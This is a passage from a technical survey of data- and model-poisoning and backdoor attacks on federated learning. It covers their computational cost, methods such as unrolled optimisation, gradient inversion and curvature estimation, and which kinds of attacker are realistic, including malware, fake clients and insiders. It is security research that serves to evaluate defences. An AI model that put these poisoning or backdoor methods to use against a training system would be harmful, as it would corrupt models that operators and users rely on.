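| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting the Hessian | d³ | d² |
| Solving for one vector by conjugate gradients | (T + √κ)d | d |
| Unrolling, working backwards | Td | Td |
| Unrolling, working forwards | pTd | pd |
| Penalty method | Td | d |

Inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of d³ operations for a model with d parameters, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ for 11 million parameters. The conjugate gradient method avoids the inverse by using repeated Hessian-vector products to find the one vector the attacker needs. The attacker must still train the model to completion before each update to the poisoned examples, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say can be intractable for deep networks. They therefore unroll a limited number of training steps, as Anticipate does,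 and work backwards through them.

With the forward method, the attacker doesn't need to store earlier steps but has to track how every parameter responds to every value in the poisoned examples. For ten CIFAR-10 images, which contain 30,720 values, and a model with 11 million parameters, these responses would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The parameters from 100 steps of backward unrolling would take up 4.4 gigabytes. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an earlier paper from the same research group, warns that even storing the parameters from every step can be prohibitive for deep networks. Some versions of the backward method avoid storing them.

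In the penalty method, the attacker optimises the model and the poisoned examples together, and penalises any model where the gradient of the training error is not zero. This pushes the result towards a model that honest training could have reached. Each step needs a Hessian-vector product but no stored history of earlier training steps. Mehra and Hamm apply the method to data poisoning, among other problems. It would not directly replace Anticipate's simulation, because it describes a model that has finished training, while Anticipate's attacker wants to predict how a few particular rounds will affect its update.

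An attack on federated learning can avoid most of this computation if the model is simple enough. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020) describes AT²FL, an attack on a system in which each client has its own linear model and a table of relationships links the models. The attacker adds examples to some clients' data and changes them step by step to increase the error of chosen target clients. For the two error functions in the study, least squares and hinge loss, the paper derives short formulas for how the target's model responds, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through a deep network or invert a Hessian.

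AT²FL did serious damage when the attacker could add examples to the target clients' own data. The added examples equalled 20% of each attacked client's clean data. In a test with data from 30 people's phone sensors, AT²FL raised the error rate in recognising whether someone was sitting from 2.6% to 29.4%, while random examples raised it to only 3.3%. When the attacker could poison only other clients, the error rate rose to 3.4%.

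The formulas also contain the target client's data and model, and the strength of the target's relationship with the poisoned client. An attacker that has taken over the target knows its data and model, but one that poisons only other clients would have to get this information some other way. The attack therefore takes little computation but requires the attacker to know a lot, and the closed formulas don't apply to deep networks.

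### Finding data that produce a malicious update

A data poisoner can also avoid simulating training by working out the gradient it would send as a model poisoner, then searching for training examples that produce nearly the same one. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) borrows the search method from privacy attacks, which reconstruct private images from their gradients. Unlike a privacy attacker, a poisoner can't be sure that any image produces the gradient it wants, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the model has parameters.

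The attacker knows the current model, the training method and the aggregation rule, but not the honest clients' current data or gradients. It estimates the honest gradients from its own dataset, which comes from the same distribution. In the most successful version, it builds a target gradient with *A Little Is Enough*, then adjusts its images until their gradient is as close to that target as possible, keeping every colour value within the normal range.

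Each adjustment requires second derivatives, because the attacker has to know how the gradient with respect to the parameters changes when a pixel changes. The same identity works here if the software differentiates vᵀ∇f with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, so the attacker never needs the full table of 3,072 pixels by millions of parameters. But the attacker has to repeat the search at every training step, since images that produce the right gradient for one version of the model may not do so for the next.

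The amount of computation depends on the share of poisoned data. Suppose each search takes 100 adjustments, and each adjustment takes as much computation as two to four gradients over the poisoned images. The search then takes two to four times as much computation as the honest gradient for the rest of the batch if 1% of the batch is poisoned, and 50 to 100 times as much if 20% is poisoned.

With plain averaging and stochastic gradient descent, 1% poisoned data was enough to make training diverge in three of four runs, and accuracy fell to that of random guessing. With Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients, 5% poisoned data also caused a large drop in accuracy.

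The attack failed with Adam, a training method that rescales each step. With 1% poison, the best accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. With 20%, it was 62.1%, and the model took 22 passes through the data to reach it instead of four. When the attacker could send the malicious gradients directly, 1% was enough to reduce the model to random guessing under Adam too.

Restricting an attacker to training data makes the attack weaker and increases the computation it needs. Bouaziz and colleagues note that Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and others had considered gradient-based data poisoning too computationally intensive. Their results show that it can work on a small model, but they say the amount of computation kept them from testing larger models and datasets. The attacker must also receive the model at every step, so a phone in Google's new system for Gboard could not run the attack.

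### Estimating curvature from past global models

A client can estimate a Hessian-vector product from global models it has already received, without differentiating anything. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses this to cheat servers that pay clients according to how much they contribute. Such a server often scores a client by how closely its update matches the combined update, so the malicious client predicts the next change in the global model and sends that prediction as its own update.

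The prediction is

next change = last change − H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where H is an average Hessian along the path from the previous global model to the current one. Suppose a model has one parameter, which moved from 2.0 to 2.4 and then to 2.7. Its change shrank from 0.4 to 0.3 after the parameter had moved by 0.4, which suggests a curvature of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The next change should therefore be 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225, which takes the parameter to 2.925. FMPA's smoothing method predicted 2.8 from the same history.

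For a full model, the client uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the product from the last few changes in the parameters and in the updates. Two or three past changes are usually enough. If the estimated product is longer than the last change in the global model, the client treats the prediction as unreliable and either trains honestly or repeats the last global change.

With a small image classifier, ACE's calculation took 0.004 seconds per round on a graphics card, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. The calculation needed about 42 megabytes of extra storage. A client that uses ACE therefore does far less work than an honest one, even though the method approximates second derivatives. However, ACE needs the global models from successive rounds, which phones rarely have.

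ACE raises the malicious client's contribution score without lowering the model's accuracy, as Xu and colleagues intended. Its speed is therefore not evidence that an equally fast attack could do damage. An untargeted attacker could use ACE's prediction to estimate the honest mean, as FMPA does with its forecast.

The L-BFGS estimate would be much less useful for making a backdoor last. L-BFGS estimates curvature only from the directions in which the global model and its updates have recently changed, and assumes a single default value in all other directions. Anticipate's attacker wants to find directions in which honest training does not move the model, and the global model's history contains little information about the curvature there.

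### Searching for a single number

Many untargeted attacks avoid second derivatives by fixing a harmful direction in advance and searching only for how far to move in it. Bouaziz and colleagues do this to build the target gradients for their own attack. *A Little Is Enough* sets the multiplier z by a formula. Bouaziz and colleagues instead try the aggregation rule on gradients from the attacker's own data and choose the z that moves the server's result the furthest.

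This kind of search can be cheaper than it looks. In Min-Max, the attacker tests different values of γ by measuring the distance from b + γp to each known update u. The squared distance is

‖b − u‖² + 2γ p·(b − u) + γ²‖p‖²

The attacker can calculate the three vector products once. After that, each new value of γ takes a few operations per update, however large the model is. In the earlier example with four benign clients, the squared distance to the farthest update was 0.18 + 0.6γ + γ² and the limit was 0.72. Setting these equal gives γ = 0.49 without a search.

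The same shortcut works for Krum because its scores are sums of squared distances. Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum may therefore have been so slow in the benchmark partly because the software reran the whole rule for each attempt.

A scalar search takes little computation because it varies only the size of a change and keeps its direction fixed. It can find the largest change in that direction that passes a filter, but it doesn't test whether another direction would do more damage or last longer.

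### Training an attack in advance

An attacker can also do the heavy computation before its turn comes. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022) proposes doing this with model-based reinforcement learning, and *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) applies learning to backdoors. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action. In the model-based version, it practises in a simulation of the real system.

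The program learns from the scores, so the simulation doesn't need second derivatives from differentiating through the clients' training, but it does need many trials. If the attacker practises on 1,000 simulated training runs, each with 100 rounds and ten clients, it has to simulate a million rounds of local training. It can do this over days or weeks, on any computer it has access to. During the real round, it only has to feed the current information into the policy and carry out the action the policy returns.

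Before it starts, the attacker has to guess the honest clients' data, the aggregation rule and the number of clients per round for its simulation, and a wrong guess could make the policy useless. Anticipate's attacker also has to guess other clients' data, but it starts each simulation from the actual global model and can correct for anything that has changed since its last turn.

In A3FL, the attacker spends computation on optimizing the trigger instead of the update. The trigger has at most 3,072 values on a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker can optimize it using only first-order gradients. But fixed triggers often fail as the global model changes, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). Unlike a policy learned in advance, the trigger therefore has to fit the current model, so the attacker does at least some of the optimization during the round.

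### Larger models

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much computation an unrolled attack needs against a large language model. The language models in Wen and colleagues' experiments were transformers with only three layers. The closest measurement is a timing of BERT on sequences of only 32 tokens, where a Hessian-vector product took up to about five times as long as a gradient.

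The memory requirement is easier to estimate. One copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing 50 copies, as in a simulation of five rounds with ten clients, would take 1.4 terabytes, not counting layer outputs.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this considerably. It leaves the original parameters fixed and trains two thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters, but at rank 8, a common setting, its two thin matrices have only 65,536 in total. If clients train such pairs for 64 weight matrices, each client updates 4.2 million parameters. Fifty copies of these parameters take up less than 1 gigabyte, in addition to one copy of the fixed model.

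LoRA doesn't reduce the computing time nearly as much, because computing each gradient and Hessian-vector product still involves all 7 billion parameters. In ordinary training, LoRA saves about a third of the arithmetic because it doesn't require gradients for the fixed parameters. The attacker must also still store the layers' outputs for every simulated step, and their size depends on the text's length and the model's size rather than on the number of trained parameters.

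## Which combinations of knowledge, computing power and access are realistic?

A study can give its attacker any mixture of knowledge, computing power and access, but real attackers are limited to certain combinations. A compromised phone holds genuine data but computes slowly, while a fake client on the attacker's own server computes quickly but has no real user. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes two largely separate lines of research. Studies of compromised clients assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of the genuine devices, while studies of fake clients assume that the attacker controls more than 10% of all clients.

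### Malware on other people's phones

An attacker who breaks into a phone gets its owner's data and can replace the update that the phone sends. Mouri and colleagues argue that this can be done on a large scale without any communication, and sketch an attack on a system such as Gboard. The malware spreads through a malicious app or an unpatched flaw. If it finds that the phone takes part in federated learning, it installs a rootkit that intercepts the training and writes a harmful update. The attack doesn't use a command server, which a firewall could detect and whose failure would stop the attack.

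Malware that never contacts the attacker also has disadvantages. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker may need a skilled team to keep its code working as the app and its training tasks change, and silent malware can't get those fixes. Each phone also has to do all its own calculations and receives only the global models from the rounds it joins.

Mouri and colleagues name the Triada, Stuxnet and Joker malware as precedents. They describe Joker as secretly sending data off the phone, so it is evidence that malware can communicate unnoticed, but not that it can work alone.

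With a command server, the attacker can update the malware, pool honest updates from several phones and run heavy calculations on other machines. Mouri and colleagues call this impractical and cite Shejwalkar and colleagues in support. But Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that compromised clients can exchange data and updates. They object mainly to the cost of breaking into many phones and keeping control of them, and malware that doesn't communicate avoids only part of that cost.

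### Fake clients and admission checks

Fake clients are much cheaper than compromised real ones. Mozaffari and colleagues note that an attacker can use free Android emulators to run many fake clients on one machine, with full control over each. The clients can pool every global model they receive and use the machine's full computing power. However, they have no genuine data, and the server has to admit them.

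A server can require attestation, in which a device proves that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. Emulators and phones whose owners have removed the built-in protections should fail this check. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out this way. If an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, they argue, the operator should fix its attestation before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that fake clients cannot join Gboard's or Siri's systems, but think that apps built on third-party federated learning software may be vulnerable.

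An attacker could also buy real phones. At the $25 each that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, 1,000 phones would cost $25,000. The attacker can connect them to its own server without passing anyone else's firewall. To send hand-written updates, it still has to break the phones' protections without failing attestation. Otherwise, it can only feed the phones false data.

### A few real phones and many fake ones

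Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attacker that compromises a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. They assume that control of a hijacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target app. An attacker who needs 200 compromised clients would therefore have to buy control of 20,000 devices, while an attacker who needs 200 fake clients would have to buy control of only 200.

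The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with the median as the aggregation rule. The federation started with 1,000 genuine clients, the data were non-iid, and the server picked 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds. About 20% of the clients were malicious. The last column gives the model's highest accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Best accuracy |
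|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78 |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29 |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.71 |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49 |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61 |

One compromised client was therefore almost as useful as 200, even though its data included only one photograph of an aeroplane and no examples of three of the ten classes. Part of the gap between the first two rows may come from a better attack method rather than from the data. The purely fake clients used MPAF, which is not adapted to the server's aggregation rule, while the others used an attack tailored to the median.

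The cost gap also depends on the assumption that only one hijacked device in 100 runs the app. An attacker targeting a keyboard app preinstalled on most phones would discard far fewer devices.

A hybrid attacker could have both the real data and the fast hardware that Anticipate needs, while silent malware or purely fake clients would struggle to have both. About 100 images were enough for a strong Anticipate attack on CIFAR-10. Clients in Mozaffari and colleagues' set-up hold 50 images on average, so two or three compromised clients would supply enough. Mozaffari and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so it is unknown whether a hybrid attacker could use Anticipate successfully.

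### Can the extra computation fit into a round?

Wen and colleagues rely on ordinary delays and faster hardware to give Anticipate enough time, but they tested neither against a deadline.

The argument from delays doesn't separate the risk of looking suspicious from the risk of being discarded. A late update doesn't look suspicious, because many honest phones are slow, but the server may still discard it. Wen and colleagues cite *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, a 2019 description of Google's production system by Bonawitz and colleagues. In that system, the server invites about 30% more phones than it needs so that it can drop the slowest. Rounds for one keyboard model took two to three minutes. The delays therefore help a malicious client avoid suspicion but don't give it extra time.

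Faster hardware helps an attacker only if it is far faster. By the earlier estimate, Anticipate takes thousands of times as much work as honest training, and phones differ in speed by far less than that. Chen and colleagues quote a benchmark in which an image classifier takes 1.7 milliseconds on an iPhone 16 Pro and 3 milliseconds on a Samsung Galaxy Tab S8, a difference of less than a factor of two.

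An attacker with a server, though not one with only a phone, can probably run Anticipate within a short deadline against a small model. Making 100 adjustments in three minutes, with one local step per simulated client, requires computing the equivalent of about 90 to 180 gradients a second. A current data-centre graphics card can probably do that for a network as small as ResNet18. Eight local steps would require about eight times as much computing power.

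The attacker then has to connect their server to the federation. A compromised phone can forward the global model to the attacker's server and receive the malicious update back. For ResNet18, that adds 44 megabytes in each direction, as much as the phone already exchanges with the federation's server if neither side compresses the model. Attestation doesn't rule this out, because it checks the phone and not where the update was computed. But the phone now communicates with the attacker's server during the round, which Mouri and colleagues' threat model forbids. Running a fake client on the attacker's server avoids the extra traffic, but the attacker has to get it past admission checks and find data elsewhere.

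Asynchronous training, as in Meta's Papaya system, relaxes the deadline because clients don't have to finish before a round ends. But other clients keep changing the model while the attacker calculates. An attacker using Anticipate would therefore be optimising an update for an outdated model, and a server that gives outdated updates less weight would weaken the attack further. The attacker would have to predict the changes made during the calculation as well as those made after it, which Wen and colleagues did not try.

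The deadline may be looser in cross-silo training. If the server needs an update from all ten hospitals, it has to wait for the slowest one. A hospital also has its own data, receives every global model and may own suitable graphics cards, so it can run Anticipate without breaking into any other system. However, it takes part in every round, and in Wen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Anticipate's advantage over an ordinary backdoor attack was much smaller when the attacker did so.

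Many attacks need much less time than the deadline allows. The strongest model poisoning attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, projected gradient ascent, needs only ordinary gradients. The attacker trains the global model to increase its error, then rescales the update to pass the server's rule. The attacker also trains honestly on some data to learn how long a normal update is. All this takes perhaps twice as much computation as an honest client's training, which a reasonably new phone can handle.

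### The case that production systems are already safe

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that most published poisoning studies describe attackers who will never appear in production systems. They classify untargeted attackers by whether they write updates directly or only change the data, whether they know the global model, and whether they act repeatedly or only once, before training starts.

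The answers give eight combinations, and the researchers rule out six. An attacker who can write updates has broken into the device and so can also read the global model, which rules out the two combinations where the attacker writes updates without seeing the model. An attacker who can read the model has broken in and would choose repeated model poisoning, the most powerful option, which rules out three more. The sixth is repeated data poisoning without access to the model, because that attacker has nothing to respond to during training. Querying the app doesn't help, because the phone makes predictions with a different model from the one being trained.

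Two kinds of attacker remain realistic. A data poisoner changes the data on some clients once, without knowing the model. A model poisoner breaks into devices and chooses the updates they send in every round for which the server selects them. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a data poisoner can reach up to 0.1% of clients and a model poisoner up to 0.01%.

Their argument assumes that anyone who can read the model can also alter the update. This may not be true if the phone's software protects the update but leaves the model readable in memory. An attacker on such a phone could adapt its poisoned data to each new model, as Bouaziz and colleagues' gradient-matching attack requires.

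### What 0.01% of clients can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both attackers against plain averaging. In their introduction, they report the following accuracies, in per cent.

| | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The researchers conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. But their results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, where model poisoning lowers accuracy by about 2 points instead of 10, and data poisoning by about 5 instead of 2. The simulated federations are also too small for these percentages of compromised clients. 0.01% is three or four of the 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, but only a tenth of a client among the 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and the researchers don't explain how they simulated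 that.

How Shejwalkar and colleagues measure accuracy matters even more. The model poisoner attacks plain averaging by multiplying its update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰. They write that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one client that does this. Yet they define attack impact by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that reaches 73% and is then destroyed is still recorded at 73%.

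On FEMNIST, the server picks 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients malicious, each round has a 0.5% chance of including one, so the first is picked after about 200 rounds on average. Only about 8% of training runs would never include one. The reported accuracy may therefore show how much the model learned before the attack, not whether it withstood the attack. An operator who noticed the collapse could restore an earlier copy of the model, but would face the same risk when training resumed.

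Larger rounds make the problem worse. If the server picks 6,500 phones per round, as Google's older Gboard system did, each round has a 48% chance of including at least one malicious phone. Under plain averaging, the server would probably receive the first enormous update within two or three rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that larger rounds strengthen this attack.

The results for robust rules are more convincing. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets. In a longer test, with the share of model poisoners raised to 0.1% and 5,000 rounds of training, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5%. Norm bounding also takes little computation because the server only measures the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum would have to compare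 about 12.5 million pairs of updates with 5,000 clients per round.

These tests cover only untargeted attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether norm bounding would stop a backdoor. Anticipate gets past norm bounding, but its attacker made 2% of the contributions in the attack period, 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attainable.

### What data poisoning costs

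Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss gradient-based data poisoning as computationally intensive and ineffective. Citing Fang and colleagues, they write that one such method takes about ten days to compute the poisoned examples for part of MNIST. This figure is second-hand and applies only to that method, which works backwards through the training of a central model.

Ten days is also not obviously too long, because a data poisoner that acts once, before training starts, can take weeks and rent any computer. Its main difficulty is that it doesn't know the model it is attacking. When Shejwalkar and colleagues used a substitute model to choose a data poisoner's false labels, the attack was weaker if the substitute's structure differed from the real model's. Computing time is a much greater obstacle for a data poisoner that tracks the global model, because it has to produce new examples within each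 round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues flip labels instead, which takes almost no calculation. To make the attack stronger, they give each malicious client more data, but the extra training can also make the client miss the round's deadline. An honest FEMNIST client in their tests has about 20 examples, while a malicious one has 20,000. The phone's genuine software has to train on all of them, which takes 1,000 times as long as honest training. The researchers consider 100 times the average amount of data realistic for a phone, but even that could take too long if honest training takes up more than a small part of the round. As a simple defence, they suggest that servers limit how much data each client may contribute.

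### How many clients can an attacker control?

The estimates of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of hijacked phones. Other researchers who also aim for realism allow far larger shares of malicious clients. Bi and colleagues consider up to 5% practical for data poisoning and 1% for model poisoning. At those levels, accuracy in detecting spam messages and Android malware fell by at most 0.14% under data poisoning and 1.52% under model poisoning. Chen and colleagues use 1 to 10%. The share considered practical therefore varies by up to a factor of 1,000 between studies.

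How hard it is to control a given percentage of clients depends on the size of the federation. For an app with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, and the 25% that some attack studies assume is 250 million. An attacker who adds 1,000 cheap phones to an app with 10,000 users controls 9% of its clients, but the same phones would make up only 0.1% if the app had a million users.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*. They accept that effective poisoning is too expensive against systems as large as Gboard and Siri, but argue that it is feasible against the many small and medium-sized applications that developers build with public libraries. The operators of these applications may also be the least likely to have strict admission checks.

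In cross-silo training, one malicious organisation among ten is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical there because the participants have signed contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. These conditions make an attack less likely, but they don't limit what a dishonest participant could do. For this setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, with 50 organisations whose own users supplied false data, and found negligible effects.

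Mouri and colleagues likewise write that breaching several secure organisations is extremely difficult, but most of their experiments simulate cross-silo training with 20% of the clients compromised. Those results show how XFED works against different aggregation rules, but don't support the scenario of malware on separate phones.

### Do defences need worst-case attackers?

Researchers who propose defences have a reason to assume too many malicious clients. An operator can't know how many it will face, and a rule that withstands 20% should also withstand 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues recognise that earlier studies wanted a worst-case analysis, but object that readers then apply the conclusions to production systems. If norm bounding fails against 20% malicious clients, an operator may replace it with a rule that needs more computation or lowers accuracy, even though the attacker it faces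 could never control that many clients.

Many worst-case tests let the attacker control an unrealistic number of clients but are still not very severe. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that propose defences. Almost 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, and over 95% left out leading attacks such as those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. About half used only iid data, which makes malicious updates easier to detect.

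The choice of dataset can hide this weakness. Khan and colleagues ran Fang and colleagues' attack against the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. A paper that tested the defence only on MNIST would report that it works. Khan and colleagues call 20% unreasonable in practice, but use it because most defence papers do.

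They also found that about 40% of the papers had each client send a single gradient per round. This takes many more rounds than federated averaging, which needed only 5 to 20% as much communication in their tests. The extra rounds give the attacker more chances to act, so an attack can look stronger because of how the honest clients train.

More recent work applies similar criticism to backdoors. In the conference version of their benchmark, Dao and colleagues write that many studies rely on unrealistic threat models. Chen and colleagues compared six backdoor attacks under ideal and practical conditions. Under the practical conditions, the server chose 10 of 100 clients at random, the clients had uneven data and hardware, and some lost their connection. The attacker controlled 1 to 10% of the clients and could not enlarge its updates. The server used plain averaging.

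Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On the Texas100 dataset, an attack that targets rare inputs still worked consistently, while Neurotoxin, the distributed backdoor attack and model replacement did not. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Backdoors can therefore work even when clients are selected at random and only a small share are malicious, at least without a robust aggregation rule.

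The comparison changes many conditions at once, so it doesn't show which of them weakened the attacks. Model replacement works by enlarging its update, which Chen and colleagues prohibit because it visibly damages the model's ordinary accuracy, so the attack's poor results are partly due to their own rule. They also criticise attacks that need extra computation, but their simulator, as they describe it, doesn't make a malicious client late when its attack takes longer.

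An aggregation rule that survives a worst-case test, such as a strong attack by a fifth of the clients, gives the operator a safety margin. If the rule fails, the operator needs a second test with a realistic attacker, because the failure may depend on the attacker having more information or controlling more clients than any attacker could obtain. A paper that claims a new threat needs this realistic test from the start.

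### Plausible attackers

The table combines the limits on access, information and hardware. It assumes a server that encrypts its connections and sends global models to its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated the shares for large apps. In Google's new system for Gboard, phones upload data and receive no model, so the only attackers that remain are insiders and the data poisoner in the first row.

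| Attacker | Sees | Computes on | Controls | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoner | Data on its own clients, but no global model | Any computer before training; the phone during a round | Training data on up to 0.1% of clients in a large app | Label flipping; examples computed in advance for a guessed model |
| Silent malware | One phone's data, and the global model when the server selects that phone | The phone, before the round closes | Updates of up to 0.01% of clients in a large app | Gradient ascent; XFED if the phone receives successive models |
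| Botnet with a command server | Pooled data, global models and honest updates from its phones | A server, if the result returns in time | The same share, with more risk of detection | *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max without benign updates; Anticipate against small models |
| Fake clients | Pooled global models, but no genuine data | The attacker's server | 10% or more of a small system with weak admission checks | MPAF, PoisonedFL |
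| Fake clients and a few compromised ones | The same, plus a few clients' real data | The attacker's server | The same share as fake clients | Attacks that need honest updates, computed from generated data; possibly Anticipate |
| Dishonest organisation | Its own data, every global model and, under plain averaging, the others' previous average | Its own data centre | One of 2 to 100 clients, in every round | Model replacement if the server doesn't limit updates; Anticipate |
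| Insider at the operator | Every update, unless secure aggregation or encryption hides it | The operator's servers | Possibly the global model itself | Direct changes to the model, without malicious clients |
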